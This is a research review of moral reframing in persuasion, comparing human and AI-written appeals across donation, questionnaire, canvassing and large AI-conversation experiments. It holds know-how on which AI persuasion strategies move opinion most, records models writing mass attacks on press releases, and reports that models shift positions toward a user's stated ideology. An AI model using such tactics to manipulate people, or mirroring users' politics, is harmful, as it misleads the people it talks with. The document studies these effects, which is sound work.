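GPT-4.5 raised more money in both experiments. The differences were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post. Among people who gave anything, the model's three posts received on average 52.7% of the donated money in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second. Donating is a stronger test of persuasion than rating an opinion on a scale, although the researchers provided the money and participants saw all six posts on one page.

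The experiments also tested personalisation. One post from each source was generic, one addressed the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one addressed someone with different traits. In the first experiment, accurately personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second they raised more, receiving 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts addressed to the wrong audience. In the same experiment, addressing the wrong audience cut readers' ratings of the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts from 4.94 to 4.55 on a 7-point scale, but barely changed their ratings of human posts (4.40 and 4.44). One possible reason is that GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more heavily, which made a mismatch easier to notice.

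Caffier and colleagues compared the posts using LIWC, a commercial program that measures how much of a text falls into categories such as moral or emotional words. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.86 means that the average model post used more moral language than about 80% of the human posts. For a *d* of 1.09, the figure is about 86%. Compared with Carrasco-Farré's counts, LIWC's scores are better evidence that a model can use denser moral language than people do, because the scores are percentages of a text's words.

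The result for emotion differs from Carrasco-Farré's, since GPT-4.5's posts were much more positive than people's. The instructions may explain this. Caffier and colleagues invited all writers to use emotionally engaging language and relatable values, and the model may have followed these instructions more fully than people did. This could also explain its greater use of moral words, so it may not use more moral language by default.

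The moral words could have raised the extra money. The model's leads in moral language and donations were both larger in the second experiment, which fits this idea. But the untrained writers in that experiment also wrote much shorter posts, and two experiments with the same model posts are far too few to establish a trend. In both experiments, GPT-4.5 also used longer words, a more varied vocabulary and a more analytic style than people did. Any of these could have increased donations, as could its more polished prose. Caffier and colleagues call the analysis of wording exploratory and make no causal claim.

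### Moral and factual language together

A model's text can contain both more moral appeals and more factual arguments than a person's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models contain more emotional language than people's essays, and also more statistics, logical arguments and expert opinion. People more often argue from personal experience. Counting words from a moral dictionary measures one part of this difference, and counting factual claims measures another. If a model's messages score higher on both, finding more moral words in them does not contradict experiments that attribute their persuasiveness to facts.

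A similar contrast appears in ordinary advice, where nobody has asked the model to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each into a question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then discussed the questions with simulated users. An annotating model labelled which of 40 persuasive techniques appeared in 7,657 of the models' replies and in 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

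Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. The models' replies also cited evidence more often, by 11.2 percentage points. The human comments more often appealed to negative emotions (by 10.3 points) and to the experience of a non-expert (by 7.8 points). The models' replies were warmer on mental health, where 53.1% included encouragement, compared with 19.6% across all topics.

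The labels describe techniques rather than moral foundations, so these results can't show whether the models used more moral appeals. For example, "This policy is unfair because it costs poor families twice as much" could count as an appeal to logic even though it also appeals to fairness. Moral language may be common in replies the audit classes as logical.

The share of messages in the audit that contained at least one persuasion technique is less meaningful. It was 99.96% for model replies and 63.4% for Reddit comments, but chatbot replies tend to be long, and a popular comment may be a single joke. The annotating model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the five models studied. In a trial set of model replies, two human annotators agreed well on common techniques and less well on rarer ones. The large difference in appeals to logic is probably real, but a difference of a few points in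 a rare technique may not be.

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, appeals to logic rose to 77.4% of replies. Framing (presenting an issue so that one side of it stands out) rose by 18.4 points. Invitations to reflect fell from 21.3% in ordinary conversations to 3.7%. An instruction to persuade thus made the models more one-sided and more argumentative, so experiments that use one may not represent everyday conversations.

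### Attacks on press releases

Models use different moral vocabulary for different assignments. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) had three models attack 972 press releases from ten US agencies and laboratories, most of them in defence. For every release, each model wrote a press statement and a social media post using each of 23 persuasive techniques, such as exaggeration and name-calling, which produced 134,136 attacks in total. Kao and colleagues then used a moral dictionary to calculate each moral foundation's share of the moral words.

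| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Care ranks first or nearly first for every model, with fairness far behind. These margins are not a reliable measure of how much the models preferred care to fairness. By Carrasco-Farré's count, people in Anthropic's experiment also used more than four times as many care words as fairness words, so some of the ranking probably comes from the word lists. Some comes from the topic, because it is hard to attack a defence agency without words like "protect" and "security". Human attacks on the same press releases would have helped with both problems, but Kao and colleagues had none for comparison.

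They also counted only virtue words, not vice words, which is an awkward choice for a collection of attacks. A writer who accuses an agency of cheating taxpayers is appealing to fairness, but their count would leave out the word "cheating".

The differences between the models are more informative, since all three had the same assignments. Gemma 2 drew more on care than the others did, and Llama 3.1 drew more on loyalty. Authority words made up 26% of GPT-4's moral vocabulary over all techniques, but this rose to 42% when the task was to appeal to authority. Gemma 2 used more care words than authority words even for that task. These shares describe the mix of moral language but not the amount, and Kao and colleagues did not test whether any of the attacks persuaded anyone.

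### Which foundations models favour by default

Some researchers give models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, rather than studying the messages models write. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, asking each question 50 times. They then added up the differences between each model's five foundation scores and the average scores of various groups of people. One version of GPT-3 differed from conservatives in an online sample by a total of 1.23, and from liberals by 4.03. Most of the other models were also closest to some group of conservatives.

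GPT-3 may have resembled conservatives simply because its scores were fairly even, though it did rate fairness and care highest. Conservatives rate the five moral foundations more evenly than liberals do, so a model that gives similar answers to every question will resemble them whatever it learned in training. A later version that OpenAI had probably trained on human feedback was closest to Korean moderates.

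Later models lean the other way. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate the wrongness of 116 short scenes from 0 to 4 and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. In one scene about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty. At almost every company, the more capable models were further from the human average.

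Kirgis suggests that loyalty scenes often set loyalty against honesty, which companies train their models to favor. If so, the models' judgments may reflect the weight they give to honesty rather than a disregard for loyalty. The comparison also depends on human data from a single 2015 survey.

A different kind of test found a lean in the same direction. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in political role-plays across 20 scenarios and scored their political traits out of 20. The models averaged 16.96 for egalitarianism but only 6.14 for deference to authority and 7.12 for attachment to tradition. They scored similarly on most traits. One exception was moral certainty, where Grok scored 17.87 and Claude 10.04.

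Small models are less consistent. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave the questionnaire to six models with downloadable weights and compared them with 1,282 Norwegians. Scores for each foundation range from 6 to 36. Google's Gemma 4 scored about 33 for both care and fairness, compared with Norwegian averages of about 27, and was close to the Norwegians on the other three foundations. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B instead stood out for sanctity, scoring 26.7 compared with the Norwegian average of 20.0.

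Three of the six models failed attention-check questions. Some of their scores still looked nearly human on average, because middling answers to every question come close to many human averages. Gemma 4 passed, but it was sensitive to the format. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the numbering of the answers, a measure of its distance from the average Norwegian fell from 5.42 to 2.80. A single questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence about a model. The lean toward care and fairness is more credible because it appears across several tests and many large models.

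### Models with a political identity

A model's default matters less if the user's politics can change it. In 2022, Simmons reported that models tailor their moral justifications to a political identity, and called this tendency "moral mimicry". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model adapting to the identity it perceives in the user instead of using a stable framework of its own.

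Early models could be poor at imitating the moral views of a political group. When Abdulhai and colleagues told GPT-3 that it was politically liberal, its answers resembled those of real liberals. When they told it that it was conservative, its answers became less like those of real conservatives than they had been without any instruction, mainly because it gave too little weight to fairness. They suspect that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data. In a simulated appeal for the charity Save the Children, the "conservative" GPT-3 usually refused to give anything and pledged 24 dollars on average, compared with 96 for the "liberal" one and 93 with no identity. This fits their suspicion, since they cite research in which American conservatives donate more than liberals.

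Newer models at least shift in the expected directions when assigned an identity. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models given conservative identities put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while those given liberal identities put more on care and fairness. Political ideology and personality had stronger effects than the other traits tested, which included age and gender. The models could still be caricaturing these groups by exaggerating real differences.

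Andersen and Dichas got large shifts too. They gave the models a description of a person who values loyalty, authority and sanctity, then one of a person who values care and fairness, and added up the resulting changes in the two groups of foundations. For Gemma 4, the total was 32.6 out of a possible 60 points. But these descriptions nearly specify the answers, so the shift mainly shows that Gemma 4 follows instructions. A plainer description of an adult Norwegian taking an online survey didn't mention the foundations, but it also brought the models that passed the attention check 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average.

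A model's political positions may shift even if the user doesn't assign it an identity. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models move toward the user's stated ideology, which affected them more than race, gender, age or education did. Wording alone can also change a model's position. Replacing one side's term for an issue with the other side's term reversed the position of open-weight models in 16.9% of comparisons and that of three closed models in 4.2%.

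These are mostly tests of what models endorse, but a model can write an appeal to a value it rates as unimportant if a campaigner asks for one. In Kirgis's data, models' wording corresponded to their ratings when they explained their own judgements. For example, xAI's models used less language of care and fairness than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But in the attacks on press releases that Kao and colleagues told GPT-4 to write against an agency, about a quarter of its moral words were about loyalty, even though OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty in Kirgis's survey.

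## Experiments with moral appeals written by people

A supporter of the carbon tax writing to conservatives could replace "whoever makes the mess should pay" with a description of a polluted homeland. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did the founding experiments on moral reframing, tested an appeal of this kind in 2013. They first analysed videos and newspaper articles calling for environmental protection and found that the moral arguments were mostly about care. They then wrote one article appealing to care and another appealing to sanctity, which they called purity.

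*Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) quotes two articles from an experiment on environmental appeals, one based on care and the other on purity. The care article urged people to "start caring about the environment", while the purity article told them to regard pollution as "disgusting". Conservatives who read the purity article supported environmental laws more than those who read the care article or a control text. They also expressed more belief in global warming than those who read the care article.

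### The experiments of 2015

In 2015, Feinberg and Willer extended the idea to other issues and to liberals as well as conservatives. In four experiments, each with 258 to 306 participants, people read an article of roughly 260 to 350 words and then rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The articles used words from the original moral dictionary. For example, the purity article for universal health care warned of "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans", and the fairness article for military spending argued that the armed forces help poor people advance.

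The table converts the results to a 100-point scale, on which one point of the original scale equals 25.

| Position argued for | Matched appeal | Compared with | Readers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity | Fairness | Conservatives | 9.5 (0.8 to 18.0) |
| Universal health care | Purity | Fairness | Conservatives | 6.5 (−0.5 to 13.5) |
| High military spending | Fairness | Loyalty and authority | Liberals | 13.0 (4.5 to 21.5) |
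| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Fairness | Conservatives | 14.5 (4.5 to 24.5) |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Article on skiing | Conservatives | 13.0 (0.5 to 25.5) |
| English as official language | Fairness | Article on neckties | Liberals | 10.5 (1.8 to 19.3) |

Only the last two rows compare an appeal with a control group. That comparison matters because a matched appeal can beat a mismatched one without persuading anybody. If the fairness article had made conservatives less supportive and the loyalty article had done nothing, those who read the loyalty article would still have been more supportive. This did not happen in the marriage experiment, where conservatives who read the fairness article were about as supportive as the control group, who read about skiing.

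The intervals are wide, and several barely exclude zero. In the marriage experiment, the standard error of the difference between loyalty and fairness was about 5 points, so a difference had to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant. Small experiments that can detect only large effects tend to report effects that are too large.

The "conservatives" in these experiments were also fairly moderate. Feinberg and Willer fitted a line to data from all participants and used it to estimate the response of someone one standard deviation more conservative than average, rather than analysing conservatives as a separate group. Their volunteers leaned left. In the health care experiment, the average was 3.21 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), with a standard deviation of 1.51, so the estimate describes someone at 4.7, where 4 means moderate. In the marriage experiment,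 the estimate describes someone at 4.9. The results are therefore only weak evidence about people with firmly conservative views.

### Few people reframe unprompted

Before testing these articles, Feinberg and Willer checked whether people write such appeals on their own. They asked 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to write four or five sentences to convince conservatives who opposed it. They also asked 84 conservatives who wanted English as the official language to write a similar text aimed at liberals. Writers who persuaded later readers would enter a draw for a 50-dollar bonus. Research assistants then coded the moral foundations in each text.

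Most writers made a moral argument, but 74% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives appealed to the moral foundations of their own side, and only 9% and 8% appealed to those their opponents hold more strongly. Many writers were more likely to offend their readers than persuade them. A third of the liberals attacked conservative morality, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law.

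People are better at recognising a reframed argument than at writing one. When Feinberg and Willer showed other participants the two marriage articles or the two military articles, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more persuasive to opponents. Of those who did, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives said they still would not use it, perhaps because they disagreed with its values. The skill seems teachable. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) report an improvement after a training programme in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*.

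Published climate commentary shows little sign of being reframed to appeal to conservatives. *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* analyses 1,039 Norwegian opinion articles from five years and finds a growing emphasis on care and equality over loyalty, authority and purity.

### Attacks on Trump and Clinton

Reframing can also work against a politician. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2018) reported two experiments from about the last ten weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first, 397 people read either a loyalty message or a fairness message against Donald Trump. The loyalty message accused him of dodging the draft and putting personal interests above the country's, while the fairness message accused him of discriminating against Muslims.

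Conservatives who read the loyalty message rated their likelihood of voting for Trump at 55.8 out of 100, compared with 74.6 among those who read the fairness message. The gap of 18.9 points is based on only 85 conservatives and has a 95% interval of 6.1 to 31.6. Liberals and moderates responded about equally to the two messages, which is unsurprising for liberals because they had almost no intention of voting for Trump.

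The second experiment tested messages against Hillary Clinton on 392 new participants, and its results were weaker. Liberals who read the fairness message, about Clinton's paid speeches to Wall Street banks, rated their likelihood of voting for Clinton at 63.3, compared with 76.0 for those who read the loyalty message, about the attack on US diplomats in Benghazi. But the two groups of liberals were equally willing to accept Clinton as president, and there was no significant evidence at the 5% level, on any of the three measures, that the message's effect depended on the reader's politics. Voelkel and Feinberg advise caution about this experiment.

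Neither experiment had a control group. The fairness message may have increased conservatives' support for Trump, in which case the difference between the two messages would overstate the loyalty message's effect. Voelkel and Feinberg consider this unlikely because the matched appeal worked better in the 2015 experiments with control groups.

The messages also differed in their accusations and photographs, as well as their moral foundation. One message accused Trump of dodging the draft and another accused him of discrimination, and each had its own photograph, showing him beside soldiers or beside Muslims demonstrating against terrorism. A conservative might care more about the draft than about the treatment of Muslims, however a writer framed them. A liberal might dislike large payments from banks even if the message didn't mention fairness. These experiments show that the choice of attack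 matters, but they can't separate the effect of the moral appeal from the effect of the facts in it.

### What the matched appeal is compared with

Most experiments on moral reframing are limited because they only compare an appeal matched to the audience's moral values with a mismatched one. Usually one appeal draws on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) and the other on care and fairness. Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty tested recycling messages this way in 2013 and found that the binding appeal made conservatives more likely to recycle, and that the effect lasted over a 14-week period. In their review of environmental studies, Kim and colleagues point out that these studies lack comparisons with an ordinary, unframed environmental message.

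For example, suppose that, compared with a control group, a sanctity message raises conservatives' support for the carbon tax by 6 points, a fairness message by 2, and a plain message about petrol prices by 8. An experiment that tested only the first two would correctly find that the matched appeal, sanctity, raised support by 4 points more than fairness. But a campaigner who then replaced the petrol price message with the sanctity message would lose 2 points of support among conservatives.

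The few comparisons with non-moral messages do not show that moral appeals are more persuasive in general. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review, concludes that moral appeals can change attitudes, particularly when they suit the audience's ideology, but that non-moral appeals did as well or better in some studies, especially on issues with little moral relevance. Other experimenters found the same pattern across individuals, with a moral appeal more persuasive than a non-moral one for people whose existing attitude rested on moral concerns, and less persuasive for others. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, messages against surveillance technology and hiring algorithms persuaded people with or without a moral frame, but only the moral ones made people see their attitudes as more a matter of morality.

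A non-moral message may appeal to cost or convenience, and may contain no more checkable claims than the moral message. Few of these experiments hold the facts constant while varying the appeal, so most can't show whether adding a moral appeal persuades people more than the facts alone.

### Replications and large trials

Even the early results were mixed. In a 2014 series of studies that used one-sentence frames, matched appeals influenced conservatives in some studies and liberals in none. A Turkish replication of the 2013 purity experiment succeeded, but two later American experiments, both pre-registered, did not find the benefit they tested for.

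The first, by Kim and colleagues, made the missing comparison. They wrote separate environmental messages for loyalty, authority and purity, and checked in a pilot study that most readers could identify the intended foundation. Then 705 American adults read one of these or a control message that was also about protecting the environment but did not use the binding foundations. None of the three moral messages reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives in their intentions to conserve or willingness to receive more information. This is fairly strong evidence that adding a few moral phrases does not help. It is weaker evidence that a full article like the one in the 2013 study would not help, because the moral messages all had the same opening and last two sentences, which left little room for the appeal.

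The second, *Green and Good?* (2024), tested five moral frames in climate messages on 715 adults and measured which moral foundations each person endorsed. Matching the frame to the reader's foundations did not increase support for climate policy or make the message seem more effective, but a mismatched frame made it seem less effective. In an experiment without a neutral message, researchers could mistake this drop for a benefit of matching.

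Two far larger trials in 2026 tested moral appeals alongside other messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies with a control group, using 13,544 Americans. A journal accepts the plan for a registered report before the researchers collect the data, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. Six messages changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

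The purity message raised concern about climate change by 2.47 points, more than any other message, according to a summary of *A registered report megastudy*. A message about the scientific consensus produced the largest increase in belief that the climate is changing, 3.12 points. These results come close to the comparison of moral and factual messages that earlier experiments lacked. It is unclear from the summary whether either message's lead could be due to chance.

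The trial's results count more against the theory of moral reframing than against the purity message. If purity works because it matches conservative values, it should persuade Republicans more than Democrats. Voelkel and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied little between the parties. Only 12 of 90 tests for a partisan difference were significant. Chance alone would produce about 4 or 5, so some differences may be real, but they don't form the regular pattern that moral reframing predicts.

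No message increased donations to environmental causes, and the consensus message reduced them by 3.95 points. Changes in stated belief therefore predicted donations poorly.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents and measured their climate advocacy, such as writing to a representative or joining a group. Feinberg and Willer helped to write one that described "our sacred natural monuments" and pollution "tainting our lands". It was among the most effective of the 17 and had positive effects among Republicans. The most effective intervention overall, which raised advocacy by up to 10 points, contained no explicit moral reframing. Its message was that collective action had succeeded before and would make people feel good.

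The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) adds that both interventions moved Republicans to take financial action, such as donating or committing to divest. This seems to conflict with the other trial, which found no effect on donations, but the outcomes differ because a commitment to divest requires no immediate payment. The purity intervention also asked participants to write about whether America's natural world should be kept pure and sacred, not just read a text, and people who compose their own reasons may persuade themselves.

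A short moral appeal about the climate probably moves attitudes by a few points out of 100 compared with no message. This is much less than the 10 to 14 points in most of the 2015 results, though the issues and comparisons were different. Good evidence now supports the purity appeal as a climate message for Americans in general, and the evidence that it works only on conservatives is weak.

Evidence from outside the moral domain is more favourable to matching. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to all kinds of motivation. An earlier version of the analysis, with 604 studies, found an effect of about r = 0.20, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Moral values are only one of these motivations, and any overestimates in the individual studies also raise the pooled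 average.

Effects can also vary widely around their average. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviews meta-analyses of persuasion research and finds that the range of effects to expect in a new study often includes both positive and negative values. Failed replications should therefore be common. One reason is that experimenters typically write a single message to represent a whole category. Another writer's purity article might have persuaded more or less than the 2013 one for reasons unrelated to purity.

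### Why a matched appeal might persuade

Feinberg and Willer explain that a reframed argument works by making a position seem to fit the reader's own values. They tested this in three ways. Conservatives said the loyalty article on same-sex marriage resonated with their values more than the fairness article did. In the military experiment, liberals who had read the fairness article agreed more that the armed forces reduce inequality, and this belief statistically accounted for much of their extra support. Their view of how original the argument was did not account for the extra support once the analysis included this belief. In the experiment on official English, the researchers measured each person's values directly, and the fairness article persuaded only people who rated fairness highly.

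The third result is the most convincing, because the researchers measured the values before anyone read the article. In the other two, they randomised the article but not whether readers felt it fit their values. A reader who was persuaded for some other reason might then report that the article resonated. The statement that the military reduces inequality is also partly a factual claim, so liberals may have supported the military because they accepted new information about what it does.

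*The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, asks why moral reframing seems to work if the evidence for moral differences between groups is weak. Conservatives also rate care and fairness as highly relevant, so an appeal to either should fit their values well enough.

*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Climate messages that addressed each person's actual top value modestly increased concern and policy support across the political spectrum, while messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. On this evidence, matching a message to a person's top value matters, but party is a poor predictor of that value. A campaigner who sent every conservative a purity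 message would mismatch most of them. These results don't explain why purity messages succeeded in the two large trials, unless such messages work on people for whom purity is important but not the top value.

Another proposed explanation is that readers argue back less when a message agrees with their morals. Feinberg and Willer suggested that moral arguments might escape close scrutiny, but they did not measure what readers were thinking. In the experiments comparing people whose attitudes were based on morals with people whose attitudes were not, favourable and unfavourable thoughts about the message helped explain which appeal worked. But *Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, found signs that reframed messages about COVID-19 boosters and safe sex education in some cases made conservative Christians angrier and more inclined to argue back. Perhaps readers with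 strong convictions notice when a message uses their values to promote something they reject.

A matched appeal could also work by signaling that the author belongs to the reader's group. An article that describes same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans suggests that its author is patriotic too, and a conservative may trust the author more as a result. The evidence for this is indirect. Some researchers found that environmental messages persuade conservatives better when they come from fellow conservatives, but Kim and colleagues note two other studies that did not. A matched appeal may also make the message seem more credible. *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations* reports that liberals found appeals to care and fairness more credible, and that this partly explained the appeals' effect. Credibility mattered less for conservatives, the group that reframing research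 has studied most.

The 2026 registered report could not settle the matter because its most effective messages changed several possible causes at once, including patriotism, disgust and a sense of personal relevance.

### Canvassers who ask first

If party is a poor guide to voters' values, a persuader can ask voters what they value. Kalla, Levine and Broockman tested this approach in a pre-registered field experiment, *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (2022). Fifty-two canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which campaigns for abortion rights, spoke with voters, listened for the moral values each one expressed and adapted their appeals to those values. The experiment included 1,034 voters.

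This approach grew out of deep canvassing, a long conversation in which the canvasser draws out the voter's own views. KFF Health News describes one in Maine in which the voter concluded that she couldn't think of any circumstance in which somebody should be denied an abortion. The canvasser asked whether that meant her level of support was a 10.

The conversations had large effects on people's interest in taking action, but the evidence that they changed views on policy was weaker. An earlier study of long-form canvassing on abortion had found no effect. Tailoring may not explain the difference, because the two studies took place separately and may have differed in their voters, canvassers and timing. Since being listened to may itself be persuasive, a test of tailoring alone would require canvassers to listen equally well to everyone and then use a matched appeal with a random half of the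 voters.

### Shared values in online arguments

A similar association appears in ordinary conversations. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The discussions date from 2013 to 2015, before language models could have written the comments.

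A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each comment for 19 basic human values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement and concern for all people. These values are broader than the moral foundations. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh then measured how far each pair of people disagreed on the values they had both mentioned. If two people mentioned the same four values, and one person endorsed just one value that the other opposed, their misalignment would be 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

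Misalignment in the opening exchange did not significantly predict a delta, but misalignment over the whole conversation did, with the odds of a delta about 32% lower for every standard deviation of misalignment (a coefficient of −0.38). Commenters whose usual values, as expressed in other discussions, were closer to the poster's also did slightly better. Their odds were about 8% lower for every extra standard deviation of distance.

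Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret the first pair of results as consistent with reframing, since the alignment appears only as the conversation develops. But their final measure covers what both people wrote, so the poster may have moved toward the commenter. A poster who is being persuaded by an argument will probably start to repeat the values behind it, in which case alignment would be a result of persuasion. Conversations that ended in a delta were also longer (3.8 comments compared with 2.6), and the analysis did not adjust for length.

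Two other results suggest that deliberate reframing is less important. Successful commenters did not depart further from the values they usually expressed than unsuccessful ones did, and people who earned three or more deltas adapted no more than people who earned none. Good persuaders on the forum may instead find posters who already share their concerns.

### Moral language on GoFundMe

Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *The Effects of Moral Framing on Online Fundraising Outcomes*, analysed 14,088 American fundraising campaigns posted on GoFundMe in 2022. They scored each text on three scales, from harm to care, from unfairness to fairness and from disloyalty to loyalty. The scores measured how close in meaning all of a text's words were to the dictionary words at either end of each scale, rather than how many dictionary words the text contained. They related these scores to the number of donations,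 adjusting for the campaign's length, photos, positive or negative tone and target amount.

Kim and Hemphill's coefficients are hard to interpret because the scores vary little and the effects for three of the four categories are given as differences from the effect for animal campaigns. The table shows the approximate percentage change in the number of donations when a score rises by one standard deviation. Kim and Hemphill do not report these percentages, which were calculated from their coefficients and rounded standard deviations.

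| Type of campaign | More care, less harm | More fairness, less unfairness | More loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | +4% | +1% | −2% |
| Emergency | −3% | −21% | +18% |
| Medical | +4% | −3% | +7% |
| Memorial | +2% | −9% | +4% |

Emergency campaigns received noticeably more donations when they used more language about unfairness or loyalty. The other associations are small. Kim and Hemphill conclude that emphasising harm attracts donations in emergencies, but that association is only about 3%. They also conclude that loyalty helps in every category, but its coefficient for animal campaigns is negative and not statistically significant. They warn that negative framing can reduce the average gift to memorial campaigns, but by the same calculation the reduction is less than 1%.

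Even the larger associations may not be caused by the wording. A family that loses its home to a crime has an injustice to describe, and donors may respond to the crime rather than the wording. A fundraiser who writes about "community" and "family", two of the words that define loyalty, may belong to a large community whose members would have given anyway. Kim and Hemphill had little information about the fundraisers or donors, and they say they would need it to compare similar campaigns and estimate a causal effect.

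The scores also contain errors common in word-based measures. The paper's examples of text at the disloyal end of the scale include an appeal for money to shelter and medicate stray animals.

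## Experiments that tell a model which kind of appeal to use

A language model makes it much easier to compare kinds of appeal, because a researcher can change one paragraph of its instructions, leave the rest alone and repeat the conversation with thousands of people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment of this type. Compared with models given no strategy, models told to use moral reframing were slightly less persuasive, and models told to use facts were clearly more persuasive.

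### Eight strategies, 19 models and 707 issues

The work consisted of three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies.

Each participant read a policy position, such as reaching net zero emissions by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more, and answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The participant then exchanged text messages with one of 19 models, which argued for the position. Participants could leave after two turns and had to stop after ten. The average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards, participants answered the three questions again. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

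The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. One, the basic prompt, only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares the other seven with it. The last column gives the lowest and highest average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the four rounds of the experiment (the first study had two rounds). For the basic prompt, the average ranged from 1.6 to 4.3.

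| Strategy | Main instruction | Difference from basic prompt, in points (95% interval) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.0 to 21.8 |
| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 3.4 to 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 3.9 to 12.8 |
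| Norms | Show that similar people agree | 0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | 2.2 to 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the issue to the user's moral values | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views, then respond | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) | 0.9 to 2.5 |

Compared with the control group, the information strategy moved opinion by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. Moral reframing therefore moved it by roughly 7.6 points. That is a substantial change for a nine-minute conversation, though the model was slightly more persuasive when it chose its own approach, and about 3 points more persuasive when it concentrated on evidence.

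### What the moral reframing prompt asked for

The prompt told the model to act as a canvasser who specialises in persuasion through moral values. The model was to explore the user's fundamental values first, listen for words that indicate a moral foundation, such as fairness, care or loyalty, and then present the issue in terms of the values the user had expressed. It also had to handle conflicts between values respectfully and link the issue to larger principles. This is close to what the Planned Parenthood canvassers did.

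The prompt neither forbids nor requires facts, and questions about values use up part of a short conversation. Deep canvassing, the only strategy that did worse, also begins with questions, and the model is told to wait until it understands the user's view before offering evidence. The model made the fewest claims with these two strategies.

The shortfall for moral reframing varied between rounds:

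| Round | Difference from basic prompt, in points | Claims, moral reframing | Claims, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | −0.53 | 1.62 | 2.38 |
| Study 1, second conversation | −0.25 | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| Study 2 | −0.77 | 2.24 | 3.41 |
| Study 3 | −1.82 | 2.09 | 4.33 |

Only the Study 3 difference is statistically significant on its own. The shortfall was larger in rounds where the moral prompt caused a bigger drop in the number of claims the model made, as one would expect if the missing claims caused the shortfall. But there are only four rounds, and each estimate has a standard error of about half a point, so the ordering could easily be due to chance.

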